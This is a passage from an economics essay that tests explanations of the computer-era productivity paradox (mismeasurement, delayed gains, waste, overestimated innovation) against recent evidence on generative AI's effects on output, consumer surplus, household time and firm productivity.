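US labor productivity growth fell by more than half after 2004. Some economists blamed the statistics, this time for missing the value of smartphones and free online services. Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016; journal version 2017) tested this idea in four ways.

He first calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing. Without the slowdown, US output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. The largest estimate he could find for the additional value of the internet was $842 billion, and it relied on generous assumptions about the value of people's leisure time. He also calculated that for the industries that produce digital technology to account for the missing output, their real value added would have had to grow almost fivefold after 2004.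 The official figure rose 64 percent.

Syverson also compared countries and found that productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30. It did not slow more in those with more broadband or bigger technology industries. With only about two dozen countries in each comparison, he could have missed a modest effect, but the effect would have to be large to explain the slowdown. Finally, he reasoned that if firms were paying workers to make things they gave away, national income should exceed national output. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from high profits rather than wages.

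Byrne and colleagues corrected the official figures for as many known errors as they could. They found large errors in the prices of computers and software, but these errors distorted the figures more before 2004, when more of the equipment was made in America. Correcting them made the measured slowdown in labor productivity slightly larger. Growth had also slowed in retailing, wholesaling and manufacturing, where measurement is relatively good.

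Byrne and colleagues also explain why most of the value of free online services does not belong in productivity. They compare time spent on Facebook or Google to playing with a soccer ball. The ball is part of GDP, but the pleasure of playing with it is not, because the players produce that with their own time. One estimate puts the additional value of free online services at the equivalent of 0.3 points a year of business output growth. Byrne and colleagues would add at most 0.04 points to productivity growth, to account for better internet connections.

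### AI at work

Explanation 3 fits AI about as well as it fitted computers. Census Bureau surveys have regularly found the highest rates of AI use in the information sector and in professional services such as law and consulting. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart 2026) lists customer support, software development, legal analysis and education among the areas where researchers have studied AI's effects. Byrne and colleagues classify manufacturing, transportation and trade as well measured, but not finance, education or most professional services. They put software in a separate group but say its prices are especially hard to measure.

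Suppose, for illustration, that AI improves the work of industries that make up a fifth of business output by 2 percent a year, and statisticians miss all of it. If those industries sold only to final buyers, the statistics would understate annual growth by 0.4 percentage points. But lawyers, consultants and call centers sell much of their work to other businesses. If half of the industries' sales are to other businesses, the missing growth is 0.2 points, about what computers contributed in the 1980s. An error of this kind could hide a modest gain from AI, but is unlikely to hide a boom.

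Improvements in public schools or nonprofit hospitals would not show up in the main productivity series. Syverson notes that it excludes government and nonprofit organizations because official estimates of their output are based largely on what they spend on staff and other inputs.

Triplett's timing objection is weaker for AI. Businesses hardly used generative AI before 2023, so any uncounted gains from it are new and have probably grown as more firms adopted it, even if statistical methods have not become worse. But statisticians presumably missed some of the benefits of older software too, and these omissions hold down measured growth only if their total increases.

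The four-country survey of executives supports a better objection. Rogelberg wrote that nearly 90 percent of the firms reported no effect on productivity. The executives were judging their own businesses, so errors in government price indexes cannot explain their answers. Some executives may also measure productivity poorly, but if AI had greatly improved their firms' output, more of them should have noticed.

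Employers could easily miss a benefit that goes to their staff. If an employee uses AI to finish an hour early and spends the hour relaxing at her desk, her employer pays for the same hours and gets the same output. Triplett calls this consumption on the job. The free hour makes her better off, but counting it as output would mean treating leisure as something the firm produced.

### What free chatbots are worth

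Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated it for AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They asked Americans who use chatbots whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists used the answers to estimate how many users would accept at each price.

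In July 2025 the average user wanted $98 a month to give up generative AI. By March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50, and the number of adult users had risen from about 99 million to 115 million. Multiplying the annual value per user by the number of users gives an annual surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual surplus at $183 billion in July 2026.

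Users differ widely in how much they value AI. In March 2026, half of them would have given it up for about $11 a month, while 12 percent refused even $500. The method counts each of those refusals as $500, so they account for $60 of the $124.50 average. The offers were hypothetical, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would accept in cash. But the $500 cap also leaves out any amount above it that the keenest users would have demanded.

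Nearly half the users in the March survey also used AI for work, and the question asked about giving up all AI tools. Some of what they value may be help with their jobs, and any additional output from that help could already be in GDP. The rest is a gain in welfare that would not raise productivity as economists define it, because GDP values products at what buyers pay. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors propose tracking such benefits in a separate measure, GDP-B.

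Even if statisticians added the surplus to output, only its growth would affect the growth rate. The $67 billion increase from July 2025 to July 2026 is about 0.2 percent of US GDP, which is above $30 trillion. Growth also appears to be slowing. The surplus rose $56 billion in the eight months to March but only $11 billion in the next four, as the number of users grew but the value per user fell slightly.

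### Time saved at home

AI may also make unpaid work at home more efficient. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. They wanted to measure the effect of starting to use ChatGPT, but people might start using it because their lives had changed, for example if they were looking for a job. The researchers therefore used browsing habits from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because households that had spent more time on sites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform were more likely to adopt it.

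Adopting ChatGPT greatly increased the time households spent on online leisure but did not change the time they spent on productive tasks, such as job hunting and education. They used ChatGPT mainly around the productive tasks. Blank and colleagues conclude that it made these tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient and that households took the benefit as leisure.

The efficiency figure is much less certain than the browsing data. Nobody observed how many job applications or travel plans the households completed, so Blank and colleagues inferred the gain from a model of how people divide their time online. Time on productive tasks did not fall, so the data do not directly show hours moving from chores to leisure. The estimated effect on leisure browsing is also very large, an increase to more than four times the original amount. Rogelberg reports that people spent the time they saved with friends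 or watching television, but the study covered only browsing on home computers, so it has no data on either.

If people do gain from using AI at home, the gain is probably growing, because the share of American adults using generative AI rose from 45 percent in August 2024 to 56 percent in November 2025. But it would not raise measured productivity, since the official figures exclude both unpaid work at home and the hours spent on it. Using AI at home can even reduce GDP. A family that does its taxes with a chatbot instead of paying an accountant may be better off, but the accountant's fee is no longer counted in output. The accountant's hours are no longer counted either, so measured productivity could rise or fall slightly.

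## Are the gains late, wasted or overestimated?

Triplett's last three explanations depend less on faults in the statistics. Explanation 5 is that the gains from computers take decades to arrive, and explanation 6 is that firms waste much of what they spend on computers. Explanation 7 is that people impressed by the number of new products have overestimated how fast technology is advancing.

### What electricity did for factories

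In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electrification had no effect on productivity growth in American manufacturing until the early 1920s. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) puts electricity's share of factories' mechanical power at about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. The share passed 50 percent only in the 1920s.

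At first, manufacturers used electric motors to turn the same shafts and belts that already carried power around the building, which added equipment without changing how anyone worked. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, because manufacturers could then redesign the whole factory. David expected the gains from computers to come slowly for the same reason.

Triplett objects that computing became cheap far too quickly for the comparison with electricity to hold. The price of computing fell more than two thousandfold in about 45 years, while the price of electricity only began to fall in the fourth decade of electric power. He argues that people therefore adopted the two technologies in opposite orders. Mills beside streams kept their water wheels because water power was still cheaper, so electricity went first to new uses, such as factories away from rivers. Computers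 replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters early on, and the new uses came later. Since firms computerize their most valuable tasks first, each new use was worth less than the one before. Triplett had to wait to use a computer as a graduate student, but by 1998 the one on his desk sat idle until he needed it.

David replied in 2000, first by disputing the prices. He cited an estimate that the price of computer services (hardware and software together) fell 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993. At that rate prices fall about fortyfold in 45 years. But he chose 1892 to 1902 as the equally early period for electricity, and its price fell only 1.3 percent a year in that decade, which favors Triplett. Electricity prices did fall much faster after 1902, by 6.8 percent a year and then by 10 percent, but by then the technology was more than 20 years old.

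His other, better answer is that the speed of the change depended on how hard it was to alter everything around the motor, including buildings, skills and routines. Cheap power did little to make those changes easier. The same goes for computers, because a firm can buy one in an afternoon but take ten years to reorganize around it.

The revival of productivity growth after 1995 fit David's argument, which he had made since 1989, that it was too early to give up on computers, though part of the revival came from faster progress in making chips. He never claimed that the parallel between computers and factory motors could be used to predict when gains would come. He found that computers' share of the services of business equipment grew 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997, compared with 26.2 percent for factory motors from 1899 to 1914. He warned that such matches are probably coincidences,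 and this one also depends on a 1997 figure that he extrapolated from 1992.

Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, applied the electricity parallel to AI in a letter published by the San Francisco Fed (2026). Her timeline has electricity reaching the market around 1880 and transforming factories in the 1920s. For AI, it gives 1990 as the first date and two question marks in place of the second. A four-decade lag would end in 2030 if counted from 1990, or in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT, and we can't tell from the history of electric motors which starting date to use.

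### The productivity J-curve

David argues that the gains have not happened yet. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) adds that the statistics understate productivity while firms prepare for a new technology.

Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who settle 100,000 claims a year. It takes 10 of them off claims for a year to rebuild its procedures around AI. The other 90 settle 90,000 claims, so measured output per clerk falls 10 percent. If the 10 had built an office instead, statisticians would have counted it as output. But the new procedures are intangible capital, meaning lasting business assets without physical form, and statisticians miss much of that.

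The next year all 100 clerks return to claims and settle 115,000. Measured productivity jumps 28 percent, which overstates the real gain, because the previous year's figure was artificially low and because some of the new output is a return on an asset that nobody recorded. If many firms do this at once, measured productivity for the whole economy dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

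For multifactor productivity, the size of the error is:

> True growth − measured growth = (unrecorded investment per dollar of recorded investment) × (recorded investment's share of output) × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose recorded AI investment is 1 percent of output and each dollar comes with $2 of unrecorded training and reorganization. If investment grows 40 percent a year and the capital stock 20 percent, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 1 percent × (40 − 20), or 0.4 percentage points. If investment growth then slows to 10 percent while the stock still grows 20 percent, measured growth is too high by 0.2 points. The error disappears once the two grow at the same rate.

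Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether unrecorded investment in AI could explain the slowdown in US economic growth. Growth was 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, a gap that amounted to $107 billion in 2017. Firms recorded $26 billion to $39 billion of AI investment in 2016, so unrecorded investment would have had to be roughly three or four times as large to account for the gap. The researchers thought this was plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms had invested much less in AI.

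Their method has a weakness that matters more now than it did then. When the stock market values a firm at more than everything on its books, they attribute most of the difference to unrecorded intangible capital. Investors' enthusiasm would produce the same difference, so the method could greatly overstate intangible capital during a boom in AI shares.

The J-curve is also hard to prove wrong, because it can explain slow measured growth as firms still investing and fast growth as the investment paying off. To test it, economists would need to count the hours firms spend on training and reorganization, without relying on share prices or the productivity figures.

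### Does 2026 look like 1996?

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares recent figures with the start of the 1990s boom. Its statistical model sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates the probability that a high-growth period is under way. For the end of 2025, the probability was 57 percent using labor productivity but 21 percent using multifactor productivity.

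These signals are weak, but so were those in the 1990s. When the bank's economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising. Labor productivity gave the more hopeful reading, as it does now, and had begun to pull ahead of multifactor productivity in mid-1996. The economists conclude there is reason for "cautious optimism".

This shows that an AI boom could be starting without yet being obvious, but it does not make one likely. The economists picked the 1990s knowing how the decade turned out, and they do not say how often the same pattern has appeared without a boom following. Labor productivity pulls ahead whenever firms invest heavily in equipment, even if the equipment later turns out to be of little use.

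### Is AI getting cheap too fast for a long wait?

Triplett's objection to the electricity parallel began with prices, and the computing behind AI has been getting cheaper faster than the computing he wrote about. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, put the fall in price at a continuous rate of 24 percent a year. This is equivalent to about 21 percent from one year to the next, or nearly sixtyfold over the 17 years. The two-thousandfold fall in computer prices that Triplett described works out at between 15 and 16 percent a year.

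Triplett's premise therefore applies to AI, and so do some of his conclusions. People can switch to a better chatbot without waiting for the old one to wear out, and the price of AI gives firms little reason to delay trying it.

His claim that later uses are worth less does not apply well to AI. It assumes that a machine does the same things at a lower price, so people start with the most valuable uses and move on to less valuable ones. AI models have gained abilities as well as becoming cheaper, and some of the most valuable uses were not available in 2023 at any price. Cheap computing also does not shorten the reorganization David described. For example, an insurer that can run a model for almost nothing still has to decide who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim.

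### Scrapped machines and abandoned projects

Explanation 6 is largely a collection of complaints, several of them Triplett's own. Firms threw computers away long before they wore out. A 1978 personal computer performed a third of a million instructions a second and a 1994 one performed 150 million, so keeping the old machines would have added very little computing power, but making them had still cost money. A failure at the Internal Revenue Service cost more than $3 billion. In April 1998 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information technology projects before finishing them.

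People also spent time unlearning old commands and learning new ones whenever the software changed. Triplett thinks this cost far more than the upgrades themselves, although firms rarely recorded it. He complains that his new e-mail program needed more keystrokes than the old one and ran more slowly. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price.

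None of this shows that computers were a bad investment overall. A company can abandon 42 percent of its projects and still do very well from the rest. Waste also lowers productivity growth only if it is growing, and nobody had measured whether it was. Triplett is also uneasy about the explanation because it requires managers to keep making the same mistake for years. If they did, he cannot tell whether the gains would come once they learned better or whether they had bought too many computers.

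In the studies of individual firms that David describes, by contrast, computers appeared to earn unusually high returns. Most of these disappeared once economists allowed for the training and reorganization that went with the computers. One firm's gain can also be another's loss, as in Triplett's stock market example. If an insurer uses computers to find the safest drivers and lure them away from its rivals, its profits rise but the country has no more insurance than before. This would explain how computers could raise a company's profits without raising national productivity.

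### What AI has done for firms so far

The four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues seems to strongly support an AI version of explanation 6. In it, 89 percent of executives had seen no effect from AI on their firm's labor productivity (defined as sales per employee) in three years. The executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

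Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and generally found that AI was improving productivity, according to Bove (2026) in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*. But the executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The researchers attributed the gap to delays in turning the gains into output. The gap would also appear if wishful thinking led executives to overestimate the gains.

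In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) use better data, from Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be most useful, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after chatbots arrived. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they found no effect on average earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

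The study did not measure output, so it does not prove that chatbots fail to raise productivity. The Danish records of company finances stopped in 2022. If an accountant got through more work in the same hours for the same pay, the data would show no effect.

In the survey, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots and trained people to use them. Across all workplaces, 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Humlum and Vestergaard interpret this as the early part of a J-curve, but Triplett might have interpreted it as more time lost to new software. Their data fit both views, and we would need to know whether checking and rule-writing take less time as people gain experience to choose between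 them.

Research inside companies suggests that workers do not always gain free time when AI speeds up their tasks. Bove describes a 2026 study of 200 employees at an American technology company, who finished tasks faster with AI but filled the saved time with more work and took fewer breaks. Most worked longer hours. If their employer does not record the extra hours, its productivity will look higher than it is.

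All of this evidence is about older AI. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The Danish records end in December 2024, before either result, and the executives were describing three years in which agents could do very little of this work.

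If a model succeeds on 41 percent of projects, someone still has to find out which ones. The index measures what a model can do with one well-defined job, and a firm's productivity depends on much more than that. But past disappointment is a poor guide to what firms will gain from models that can do much more than earlier ones.

### More new products, or a faster rate?

Triplett thinks many economists believed in the paradox because they saw new products everywhere and could not reconcile this with weak productivity figures. But productivity growth depends on how many new products appear relative to the number that already exist.

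Triplett imagines an economy where all productivity growth comes from new products. It starts with 100 products and gets 10 new ones in a year. To keep growing at the same rate, it needs 11 new products the next year and 12 the year after. After ten years it needs 26 a year, and after 20 years it needs 67. (The draft has 62, apparently a slip.) Someone who lived through those two decades would see the yearly number of new products rise nearly sevenfold while productivity growth stayed the same.

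American grocery stores are his real example. The average store carried about 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994.

| Period | Products added per year | Growth rate, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–72 | 283 | 6.0 |
| 1972–94 | 455 | 3.5 |

Shoppers in the later period saw many more products arrive each year, but the range was growing only a little over half as fast.

David pointed out that these figures record only the number of products on the shelves, so they leave out new products that replaced old ones. He combined the figures with data on product launches and assumed that the average supermarket stocked half of all new products. This implies that new products rose from 9 percent of the range in 1975 to 46 percent in 1992. The assumption is a guess, and David suspects that the average new product was worth less as brands and styles multiplied. Still, the example no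 longer shows that innovation slowed even in groceries.

Products also differ in importance. The railways first brought fresh sea fish to people in inland England, and in the 1990s Americans could buy cheap Australian wine. Triplett asks which added more to people's choices, and suspects that nobody knows.

His arithmetic explains why people could be so impressed by technology while productivity grew slowly, but not why productivity growth fell. If new products were arriving at a lower rate after 1973, economists would still need to find out why.

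### Has AI raised the rate?

AI contributed to both mathematics and laboratory science in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that new proteins based on a general-purpose model's designs showed signs of binding to their targets in lab tests.

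A list like this is only a count, and Triplett would ask what to compare it with. Mathematics and theoretical computer science offer a rough answer. In a blog post of November 25, 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an AI-assisted paper that would have been a top result of 2025. He had almost forgotten it within days because so much else had appeared. That is one expert's impression, but it is hard to explain unless the rate of new results has risen sharply.

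GDP does not include theorems, however. To raise productivity growth, AI would have to speed up the arrival of new products and better ways of making things. Baily and colleagues think it may, because they regard generative AI as an "invention in the method of invention", like the microscope. Most inventions raise productivity growth only while they are spreading, but one that makes research cheaper can keep growth higher for much longer. Baily and colleagues' examples of AI's uses in research include repairing imperfect images from telescopes, testing drugs on computer models of patients and drafting grant applications. They say it is unclear, though, whether AI saves time on writing once people have checked the result.

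Baily and colleagues offer only weak evidence that this is already happening. American patents related to AI rose by about half after 2018, before ChatGPT was released, but the number per year has stayed near that level since 2019 rather than accelerating. Patents on AI also don't measure how many inventions were made with its help. Baily and colleagues also found that the number of public companies mentioning AI in connection with research rose suddenly in 2023, to about 60 a quarter, but a company can easily mention AI without doing much with it.

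Suppose AI makes research 20 percent more productive, once, in Triplett's example of an economy with 100 products. The economy gets 12 new products in the first year instead of 10, so the rate of new product introductions rises from 10 to 12 percent. If the number of new products then grows 10 percent a year, as before, the rate falls to 11.8 percent the next year and 11.6 the year after, and eventually returns to about 10. To hold the rate at 12 percent, AI would have to keep making research more productive every year.

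Baily and colleagues point out that past productivity growth already includes the gains from machine learning and earlier computing, and that those gains may be fading. If they do fade, generative AI would have to replace them just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.
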